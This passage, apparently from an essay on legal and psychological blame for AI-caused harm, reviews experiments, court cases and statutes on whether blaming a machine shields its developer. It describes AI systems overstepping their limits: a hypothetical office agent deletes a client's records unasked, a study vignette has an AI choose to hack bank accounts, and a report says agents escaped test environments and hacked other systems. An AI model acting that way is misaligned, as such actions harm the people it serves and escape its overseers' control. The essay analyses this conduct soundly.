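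An agent that comes between a person and a harm can therefore reduce that person's blame, especially if the agent acts deliberately. Whether this helps a developer depends on whether people see its program as more like the stranger with the shampoo or the dog in the park. Malle and colleagues observe that parents have an obligation to prevent their children's misdeeds, but not those of a grown-up child at work. If people came to see AI systems as similarly independent, they might expect less of developers, and perceived agency would then reduce developers' blame under the path model too. But the comparison favours continued blame, because developers keep selling and updating their programs, whereas parents have no such continuing role in a grown-up child's work.

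### Robots on a potato farm

Kneer and Stuart tested whether people blame a machine because they think it knew about a risk. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart described a farming company, Shill & Co., that relies on a robot called Jarvis to manage its potato fields. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway. Each of the 347 participants, all in the United States, read about one of three robots:

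- an unsophisticated robot with no concept of pollution or human health;
- a semi-sophisticated robot that had both concepts, could use language and formed hypotheses about people's mental states;
- a sophisticated robot that could do all this and also had something like emotions, having learned "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery.

Half the participants read that many people fell ill, and half that nobody did.

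Participants were much more willing to say that the two more advanced robots knew they were putting people at risk, and blamed those robots more. After controlling for the outcome, the robot's sophistication explained about 35% of the variation in knowledge ratings and 13% in blame ratings. Adding emotions made no significant difference to either. This fits the path model, in which knowledge matters and feeling has no separate role. However, a robot that links distress to a low battery is a weak test of whether people care about real suffering.

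Kneer and Stuart suggest that the ability to understand other minds makes a robot blameworthy. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of that ability, because the semi-sophisticated robot also gained the concepts of pollution and health. Those concepts alone might explain why people thought it knew about the danger.

Their abstract also reports that greater sophistication shifts blame from the human user to the AI system, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants rated how much blame Shill & Co. deserved for having Jarvis manage the fields. They tended to blame the company less when the robot was more advanced, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and explained under 2% of the variation. Putting a robot that doesn't understand pollution in charge of fertiliser is a worse decision than choosing one that does, so participants may have been judging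 the company's carelessness rather than shifting its blame to the robot. They rated the company's conduct as significantly more wrong when it used the unsophisticated robot. Shill & Co. was the deployer, and the experiment included no developer.

### A person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used the same farm to compare different kinds of agent. Their 513 participants read a story in which Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Versions of the story also differed in whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser polluted the groundwater, and in whether a dry season led to serious illness or heavy rain diluted the pollution so that nobody fell ill.

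Whether Jarvis knew explained about 22% of the variation in blame, while the kind of agent explained only about 4%. Among participants who read about the robot, blame correlated 0.57 with the belief that it knew. They also seemed to mean fairly literally that the robot "knew". When Stuart and Kneer offered weaker descriptions, such as "had information" or the word "knew" in quotation marks, participants did not prefer them for the robot any more than for the person.

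When people fell ill, the robot got less blame than the person or the company. It also got less blame when its action made people ill than when the same action hurt nobody, although this difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer suggest that, when there are real victims, people want to find a responsible human and so play down the robot's guilt. If that is right, suffering turns attention towards the people behind the machine instead of shielding them. But the effect was unexpected, and in their other potato-farm experiment the outcome made no significant difference to the robot's blame.

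These results also count against the dyadic prediction that harm makes a machine look more like an agent. The robot did the same thing with and without victims, and participants did not attribute significantly more knowledge or desire to it when people fell ill. This evidence is not decisive, because knowledge and desire are narrower than agency and participants had already learned from the story what the robot knew.

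### A warning system in a car

Jarvis was a robot with a name and considerable independence. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), a study at a university in Munich, tested an AI driving assistant, which is much closer to an ordinary device. Participants read about a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility while another car with the right of way comes from the right. The assistant, which gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, is either active or inactive. Of the 746 participants in the main study, 388 read that the cars crashed and 358 that the driver avoided a crash. They rated responsibility on a 200-point scale.

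After a crash, participants held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and held the assistant 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the assistant's 137 points higher, so the assistant got more credit than blame. Participants still described the assistant as a tool. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference, which is evidence against Bigman and colleagues' expectation that a humanlike voice would increase blame.

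Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other participants the crash story without the AI label. These participants did not rate the plain warning device as significantly more responsible when it was active, and Longin and colleagues concluded that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The results strongly support the claim that the AI label makes people hold a device responsible, but they do not establish that the label reduces the driver's responsibility. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points with the plain device, compared with 28 points with the AI, and the published confidence intervals suggest that this difference could easily be due to chance.

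The changes also don't look like a transfer of a fixed amount of responsibility, because the assistant gained more than the driver lost. After a crash, the assistant gained 47 points while the driver lost 28, and when there was no crash, the assistant gained 137 while the driver lost 43.

Neither theory fits these results well. Under both the dyadic account and the path model, people should assign little moral responsibility to something they see as a tool, in the path model's case because a tool can't understand norms. Participants might have meant only that the assistant helped to cause the crash. "Responsibility" can mean causing something as well as deserving blame for it, and Malle and colleagues left it out of their model because they consider the word "hopelessly equivocal". But Longin and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about blame directly, so this ambiguity can't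 fully explain the results.

### Is knowledge just part of agency?

A defender of the dyadic account could reply that the potato-farm experiments support it, because judging that a robot knew about a risk or acted intentionally is already a way of seeing it as an agent. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) themselves write in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* that the concepts of agent, intentionality and obligation all depend on people's understanding of minds. The reply is largely right about blame on the machine. Both accounts predict that people will blame a robot more when it seems to know what it is doing, so these experiments can't show which account is correct.

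However, people can attribute general agency to a system without thinking it knew about a particular danger. Stuart and Kneer described the same decision-making robot either as knowing about the pollution or as not knowing, and this made a large difference to blame. The florist might likewise think the office agent is extremely capable but did not know that the records mattered. The dyadic account can accommodate this by focusing on what the agent intended and knew about the specific harm, but its predictions about blame on the machine are then hard to distinguish from the path model's.

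The reply also doesn't apply to the developer. People may judge whether the developer met its obligations by considering what its engineers knew and could have foreseen, which means thinking about the engineers' minds. Seeing more mind in the office agent does not change what the engineers knew.

The two accounts could both be partly right. The florist's distress might lead people to see the office agent as a possible wrongdoer, as dyadic completion suggests, and they might then use the path model's criteria to decide how much to blame it and everyone else. The accounts conflict over whether a machine's lack of feeling matters in itself, and over whether blaming the machine leaves less blame for its maker. To test the second point, researchers would have to keep the developer's precautions the same, vary how much mind the program seems to have, and ask separately how much blame the program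 and the developer deserve. The potato-farm and car experiments did not test this because they did not ask participants to judge a developer.

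## The legal view: a machine cannot carry fault

Even if the florist blamed the office agent for everything, she could not sue it. Because it isn't a legal person, a court has to trace what it did to a human or a company, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The lawyers' case against shielding starts from the fact that only the humans and companies behind a machine can owe money, however much people blame the machine.

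### Three routes to a company

The most direct claim is that a company was itself negligent. The florist could sue the accounting firm for keeping no backup, or the developer for letting the program delete files without asking. A negligence claim generally requires foreseeable harm, so either company could answer that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The program's independence can help the companies by making any particular mistake harder to predict, but it can also help the florist, because a company that knows about the risk has more reason to take care, as in the path model.

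The second route is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a human clerk had carelessly deleted the florist's records while tidying the accounting firm's files, the florist would have to prove that the clerk was careless, but not that the firm was. Nguyen and colleagues list an analogy with employers among the approaches legal scholars have explored for AI. The argument for it is that a firm should not avoid paying for a mistake by giving the clerk's job to a program.

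The analogy needs adjusting because an employer is liable for an employee's legal wrong, and a program can't commit one. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing in the same job would have been careless. In the florist's case, the human probably would have been, since a sensible clerk would check before deleting seven years of a client's tax records.

The third route is strict product liability, which the plaintiffs used against Tesla in Florida. The florist would argue that a program is defective if it deletes client records without asking. A tendency to act unpredictably might itself be the defect. But her claim could fail, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product and generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

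### When a machine that acts like an employee hurts the company

Bigman and colleagues predicted that owners would be absolved more as their robots became more autonomous. Under vicarious liability, autonomy has the opposite effect. If the log shows that the office agent compared three ways to free up space, picked one and reported back to the staff, the agent looks like a clerk doing the firm's work, and firms are liable for their clerks' mistakes. If a simple clean-up script had deleted the records, the analogy with a clerk would be much weaker, and the florist would probably have to prove that someone built or used the script carelessly.

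The reversal depends on the program acting for the company, which is different from acting independently. Employers usually aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, whose work they don't control in detail, or for what employees do purely for their own ends. A delivery company is liable if its driver hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, but probably not if the driver has taken the van on holiday. A company could therefore present a very independent program as a contractor, or argue that a bizarre action was outside the program's job. The comparison with a contractor is weak, because a contractor has its own money or insurance, while a program has neither and the company can quickly rewrite it.

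For anyone trying to hold the developer liable, a more serious limit is that the analogy applies first to the deployer. The office agent was doing the accounting firm's work, so the firm is in the employer's position. The developer looks more like the agency that supplied the clerk. It may have more control over the program than an agency has over a clerk, especially if it runs the program on its own servers and keeps updating it, but a court would have to stretch the analogy to treat it as the employer.

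A lawsuit over hiring software uses a related argument against the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleges that the screening tools Workday supplied to employers discriminated against him and other applicants on grounds including race and age. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was those employers' agent. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the court found it plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday and its tools their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf, and the alleged agent is Workday, the company, rather than its software.

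The software's apparent independence nevertheless helped Mobley. The ruling relied heavily on how automated the tools were and how much authority they had to make decisions, according to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Judge Rita Lin cited a rejection email that Mobley received at 1:55 a.m. as one example of delegation. She warned against "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" (quoted in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*). Such a distinction could let employers hand discriminatory screening to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse. If Workday's tools had only put applications in alphabetical order for a recruiter to read, Mobley would have found it much harder to argue that employers had delegated anything important.

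The ruling doesn't establish a general rule about AI. Lin decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether the tools had discriminated. The theory also relies on anti-discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and no such definition would help the florist. It also differs from ordinary vicarious liability, which holds a company liable for its agent's wrong, because here the agent itself is the defendant. The case was still going in the summer of 2026. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal over the age-discrimination claims.

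### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame the machine arose from a dispute over an Air Canada refund. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

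In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from his summary of the argument, although a BBC article attributed it to the airline. The argument was weak even if the chatbot was the airline's agent, because companies are generally liable for what their agents tell customers on their behalf.

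Rivers treated the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The negligence was therefore the company's own, and he did not need to rely on vicarious liability. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

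The tribunal clearly rejected the argument, but the case was a poor test of it. This was a small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an airline employee represented Air Canada. The airline offered no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't explain why the airline should escape liability. The developer's position did not come up. Comparing a chatbot to a web page also works best when the harm comes from incorrect text. The comparison fits the office agent less well, because that agent deleted files.

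Rivers and Lin rejected the distinction between machine and company in opposite ways. Rivers saw the chatbot as part of the company's website, and Lin saw Workday's software as doing a job that humans used to do. A company that calls its program a mere tool invites Rivers's response, and one that stresses how much the program decides for itself invites Lin's.

### Laws against the "AI did it" defence

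California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, covers deployers as well as developers and users. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for senators, cited Air Canada as an attempt at this defence but cited no case in which it had succeeded. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court.

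Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about who else was at fault. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later California Legislature analysis. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", and the victim must still prove every part of the claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

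In the florist's case, the developer could not argue that the program acted on its own. It could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, that the employee's vague request caused it, or that the accounting firm should have kept a backup. The foreseeability argument could rely on much of the same evidence as the banned defence, such as logs of the program making a plan that nobody had given it, so jurors could still hear a good deal about the program's apparent agency. The arguments about the employee and the firm don't depend on the program's autonomy, and either could lower the developer's share.

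The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 statute, approved on May 14, applies from January 1, 2027 to automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on credit, education and jobs. Its rule for dividing fault covers only discrimination lawsuits over these decisions: "fault shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault". Using the technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense" to any legal obligation. If an employer's screening program unlawfully rejects older applicants, the court will divide the fault between the employer and the developer and assign none to the program.

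However, the statute makes a developer liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer can therefore avoid liability by showing that the deployer misused the system, without mentioning the system's autonomy. A narrow instruction manual won't protect a developer that advertised a wider use.

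Colorado also limits how developers and deployers can divide liability by contract. Nguyen and colleagues expect the two to settle their shares largely this way, since both are usually companies that can negotiate. The Colorado statute voids contracts that protect either side from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination, with an exception for developers whose systems the deployer used in unintended ways. The statute doesn't create a new right to sue, and it wouldn't help the florist because she has no discrimination claim.

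### Keeping the machine out of the defendant's chair

If a legislature made an AI system a legal person, the system could bear a share of the fault. Suppose a jury assigned 40% of the fault to an AI office agent that had no money. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the victim could not collect that 40% of the damages. The law would then shield the developer even if jurors' opinion of the developer did not change.

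Several states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*.

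Liability was only one of the motives. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review, quotes Tammy Nichols, a supporter of Idaho's 2022 ban, who did not want children "to be inferior to artificial intelligences". The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, however, wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". The bill apparently did not become law. In June 2026, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* described a new act on technology in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

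Legislators who bar AI systems from legal personhood still have to decide which human or company is liable, and they may not choose the developer. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was pending in June 2026, an AI system would be "not an entity capable of bearing liability in its own right". The bill makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, and makes developers liable only for defects or negligence. The florist's claim would then be first against the accounting firm. The drafting is muddled, because the bill's definition of an owner includes a company that "creates" an AI system, so she could argue that the developer is an owner too. Even so, a law meant to stop companies from blaming their AI systems could move liability from developers to their customers.

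### The European rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) overhauls the rules on defective products. It will apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Software counts as a product, and the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In the law's preamble, published in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), legislators wrote that companies providing AI systems should count as manufacturers, including when customers use the software over the internet. They also wrote that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", which contradicts the idea that a machine's autonomy should excuse its maker.

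The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Victims normally have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, they need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Victims don't have to explain how an AI system works internally to qualify for this presumption.

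The directive differs most from much American law in how it treats other people's fault. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. In the Florida case, the jury's division of fault left Tesla owing Dillon Angulo $23.1 million of his $70 million loss. Under the European rule, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe him the full amount and could then try to recover some of it from the driver, if national law allowed. Any fault of Angulo's own could still reduce his compensation.

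Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. An AI developer might use this defence for a failure that no known test of a neural network could have revealed. The developer's own ignorance isn't enough. Countries can depart from this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

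It is also unclear how the directive will apply to chatbots. Under the preamble, software is a product but information is not, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice about medication, as Bowen Wan's parents allege, its developer could argue in a European court that the advice was only information. The patient could answer that it was the behaviour of a defective program.

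The florist would get nothing under the directive, because it covers lost data only if the victim did not use the data for professional purposes. If the office agent had deleted her family photographs instead, she might have recovered the cost of restoring them. Victims also depend on national governments to turn the directive into law. By late summer 2026, three of the 27 member states had done so and twelve had prepared drafts, according to Reed Smith.

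European regulators are also treating the companies as answerable for what their systems do. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, in the software industry's sense, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These would be regulatory investigations, not claims for compensation.

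### What the rules leave to the jury

Rules about who can be liable do not determine how a jury divides fault. A juror may think that the office agent was mostly to blame and that the developer therefore deserves only 10%. Even if the judge keeps the agent off the verdict form and forbids the developer's lawyers to blame it, the juror can still assign the developer 10% and divide the other 90% among the remaining people and companies. Jurors do not usually have to explain their percentages, so nobody may know that blame for the agent affected the result.

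The concern is realistic, because about a third of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned some fault to an AI system when the form allowed it. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare that AI systems are not sentient, but such a declaration does not stop jurors from seeing intentions in them.

Vicarious liability already solves this problem for human employees. If a jury puts 40% of the fault on a clerk acting in the course of her work, her employer is liable for that 40%, so the employer gains nothing by blaming her. A similar rule for AI would make a particular company liable for the program's share. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the main approaches in the legal literature do not automatically transfer an AI system's share of the blame to its deployer. California's statute only bans an argument, and under Colorado's, the court decides each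 company's relative fault.

The European directive avoids much of the problem, because the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim the same amount however much a third party contributed to the harm. But a court can still reduce compensation for the victim's own fault, so a developer could pay less if the court blamed the person the program injured.

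## Does blaming the machine reduce the blame on its maker?

Bigman and colleagues' argument that robots could absolve their owners combines two claims: that people blame a machine more when they see more agency in it, and that they then blame the people and companies behind it less.

Experiments support the claim that people blame the machine fairly well. Whether they blame its makers less depends largely on whether researchers ask them to rate each party's blame separately or to divide 100% among the parties. This matters because verdict forms use percentages.

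### Robot or machine?

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested how much it matters what a machine is called. In one of their stories, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod pierces their shoulder. In one version, "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod along the production line, and in the other it was "a fabrication machine". The versions were otherwise identical. The researchers wrote 24 accident stories like this, and each of 145 participants read eight, four with a robot and four with a machine.

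On seven-point scales, participants gave the robots 0.27 points more agency and 0.29 points more blame. These differences are small, but participants had only a label to judge by. A second study with 143 other people found similar increases (0.30 and 0.35). In both studies, the agency ratings could statistically account for part of the extra blame. But participants rated agency and blame together, so blame may have raised the agency ratings instead.

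A third study largely avoided this problem. Its 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot and rated its agency before they knew it would harm anyone. Some read that it had advanced sensors, could recognise people and needed little human oversight, while others read about a cruder model. All of them then read that the robot fired its machine gun during a raid on a terrorist's compound and a civilian girl died of her wounds. Participants rated the advanced robot higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15) and blame (3.53 against 2.95).

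How much agency a person tends to see in AI systems matters less. Among the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, those who saw more agency in AI systems put only slightly more fault on them. The correlation was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25, so it could be zero. The two results are compatible because descriptions that make a system seem more capable can raise the average blame on it, even if a lawyer would gain little by picking jurors who tend to see minds in machines.

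### The people in charge of the robot

Dawtry and Callan also asked about a manager who was "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety. If all the blame the robot gained had come from the manager, the manager's rating would have been 0.29 lower in the robot stories. Instead it was 0.03 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). The confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.15, so the manager is unlikely to have lost more than about a quarter of what the robot gained. This is good evidence against a zero-sum transfer of blame between the manager and the robot.

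The military study gave a similar but less precise result. Participants blamed the commanding officer about equally whichever robot fired (5.03 and 5.02). They blamed the technical operator slightly less when the robot was sophisticated (4.73 against 4.90), but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer less, but the correlation was weak (−0.16, or under 3% of the variation) and may reflect people's general views about soldiers and orders.

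None of these people built the robot. A safety manager has to keep workers away from dangerous equipment regardless of what it is called, so the path model would predict no change. The researchers also reminded participants of the manager's duty before asking for a rating, whereas a company in court would probably dispute what its duty was. Dawtry and Callan recommend that future research include programmers. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba asked about developers in their factory-robot experiments and found that participants blamed developers most, but they did not compare the robot with an ordinary machine.

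### Dividing 100% of the responsibility

The best evidence that a company can benefit comes from *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, in which the social psychologist Minjoo Joo reported three studies of AI systems that did something morally wrong.

In the first study, 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents. One was about Mia, an AI assistant in Google Photos that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated how much of a mind the AI had, on a seven-point scale covering agency and experience. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was about 3 points lower. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall significantly.

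These are correlations, since Joo did not vary how the AI appeared. They also give little support to the idea that perceived agency reduces the company's share of responsibility. When Joo separated agency from experience, perceived agency did not significantly predict the company's share (−0.90 points, p = 0.12). Joo reports that perceived experience went with higher responsibility for the company, but the printed coefficient (4.09) and confidence interval are identical to those for the AI. This looks like a copying mistake, because perceived mind as a whole went with a smaller share for the company.

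The second study was an experiment in which 163 participants read about either an AI that gave high-status people priority for Covid vaccines or one that censored important news. In some versions the AI had a personality. The vaccine system, for example, was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee, hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The personality raised the AI's rating by 0.66 points but did not significantly change the other parties' ratings, which, if anything, tended to rise.

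In Joo's third study, participants again divided the blame by percentage, this time after reading a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The story explained what the company, the programmer and the company's AI management team had each done. Some of the 101 participants read that the AI was "Tony", a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, was aware of his situation and could make intentional decisions. They gave the AI a larger share of the blame, and the company a smaller share, than the other participants did. The shares given to the programmer and the management team did not differ significantly between the groups.

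The third study's result is fragile. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and reported p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. The more usual two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, so neither would meet the conventional threshold of 0.05. Joo also had not predicted at the outset which party would benefit. Testing several parties made a significant result by chance more likely, although the company was the obvious candidate by the third study.

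Even when the AI had a name and hobbies, participants held the company more responsible than the AI. They took part in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, so most had probably never had a long conversation with a chatbot. Experience with current systems could since have made people more willing to blame an AI, or more aware that a company controls it.

Joo suggests that separate ratings made it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles, which might explain why the company's blame fell only in the studies that used percentages. A simpler explanation is that when the AI's percentage rises, the company's has to fall unless another party's falls by the same amount.

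### The same blame, a smaller share

Suppose the florist rates the developer's blame at 6 out of 7 and the office agent's at 2. If she has to divide the blame between them, and does so in proportion to her ratings, the developer gets 6 out of a total of 8, or 75%. She then sees the log in which the agent compared three ways to free up space, and raises the agent's rating to 4. The developer's rating is still 6, but its share falls to 60% because the total is now 10.

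| The florist's view | Developer's rating | Office agent's rating | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the log | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| She blames the program more | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| She blames the program and the developer more | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| She blames the program more and the developer less | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The developer's share falls each time she blames the program more, even when she also blames the developer more. Once she rates the program at 4, she would have to rate the developer at 12 to keep the developer's share at 75%, and the scale doesn't go that high. The bottom row is the only one in which she blames the developer less. A researcher who sees only the percentages can't tell which of these changes took place.

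The company's share in Joo's studies could therefore have fallen even if no participant thought any better of the company. However, if arithmetic were the whole explanation, every other party should have lost in proportion to its share, but the company's loss made up about three-quarters of the AI's gain in the first study. Joo suggests that people find it harder to see what happens inside a company, whereas a programmer is too closely involved to claim that the AI acted alone. Alternatively, the company may have had more to lose, and the other parties' losses may have been too small to detect.

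Separate ratings have a weakness too, because participants can blame one party more without blaming another less, and so can give everyone a 6. If people already rate a company near the top of the scale, the ratings also can't show much of an increase. And a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. Joo's second study was fairly small, so its failure to find shielding is weaker evidence than Dawtry and Callan's precise estimate for the safety manager.

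Other researchers can easily leave out the difference between the formats when they cite the work. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) summarise Joo as finding that perceiving a mind in an AI "diminishes accountability for the human agent". Their own experiments used separate scales, and one experiment included a developer.

### An AI that robs a bank

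Carro and Lagnado had participants from the UK and the US read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options, decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100. Other versions of the story gave the AI more or less freedom, added a developer, or described the AI as two components.

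| Version of the story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, developer did too little testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |
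| AI chooses the hack, language model and tool listed separately | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | not in story |

When the AI chose the hack instead of following an order, its blame rose by 27 points and the user's fell by 37. But the user had also done something much less bad in that case, foolishly asking a computer for money rather than committing a crime by ordering a bank robbery. Participants could therefore have reached both ratings by judging each party on its own conduct, without shifting blame from the user to the AI.

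A better test of autonomy compares the version in which the AI chooses only the hack with the one in which it also chooses the goal. In the second version, the user only tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI decides by itself to seek money and influence. This made no detectable difference to how much participants blamed either party. They still gave the user 49 points, although he had not asked the AI to do anything. Just over 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it gives no sign that blame on the user keeps falling as the machine becomes more autonomous.

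Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. When the AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack the bank, participants gave him 94 points of blame and the AI 26. When the AI ordered the hack and Henry carried it out, they gave him 87 and the AI 57. In every role, participants blamed the human more than they blamed an AI that had made the same contribution.

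People blame an AI less than they would blame a person for the same act, but it doesn't follow that an AI shields the person behind it from less blame than a human subordinate would. To test that, the researchers would have needed a version in which Henry asks a human assistant for money and the assistant robs the bank.

### The developer enters the story

In the versions with a developer, the company had behaved badly. Where the user ordered the hack, the developer had learned from security tests that its AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Where the AI chose the hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and experts said the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. About 80 people read each version.

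Participants blamed the developer heavily whether the AI chose the hack or followed an order. When the AI chose it, they blamed the developer significantly more than the AI (82 against 68), although the AI broke into the accounts. The AI's blame was 19 points higher than when it followed an order. The developer's was also 4 points higher, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

If the AI's apparent independence had shielded the developer, the developer's rating should have fallen. However, the researchers changed the developer's conduct along with the AI's freedom. If people think skipping tests is worse than ignoring their results, that difference could have hidden some shielding. The developer was also careless in both versions, so these experiments can't show how people would judge a company that had tested its system thoroughly. Such a company would have the most to gain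 from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

Participants thought the company that tested carelessly was less able to foresee the harm than the company that ignored its test results (62 against 81), but they did not blame it less. They may have reasoned that a company shouldn't benefit from ignorance it could have avoided by testing, much as Alicke argues that people can deserve blame for giving up control. Developers can still argue in court that nobody could have predicted their program's behaviour, but jurors will probably consider how hard they tried to predict it.

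Adding the developer also lowered the user's blame rating when the AI chose the hack, from 50 to 36. The drop is surprising because the new story added that Henry, the user, had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

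That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The AI's rating also fell, from 74 to 68. That drop was not significant, but a direct test did not find that the user's rating fell significantly more than the AI's. The comparison also uses participants from two separate experiments, whose average ages were 38 and 46. Still, the result suggests that a developer's carelessness can reduce the blame placed on a user.

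One result gives shielding more support. In the last version in the table, the story described the AI as a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. The user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so the format can't explain the difference. Participants may have spread the blame over more culprits, even though the software was the same. This comparison is also between two experiments, and neither included a developer. But it suggests that how lawyers describe a system's parts to a jury could affect how much jurors blame the people involved.

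### When the human has less control

Other research suggests that a machine's autonomy shifts blame from its user to the companies behind it. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm caused by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. People blamed those who used the machines less than those who did the driving or fighting themselves, and more of the blame went to manufacturers and executives as the human became less involved.

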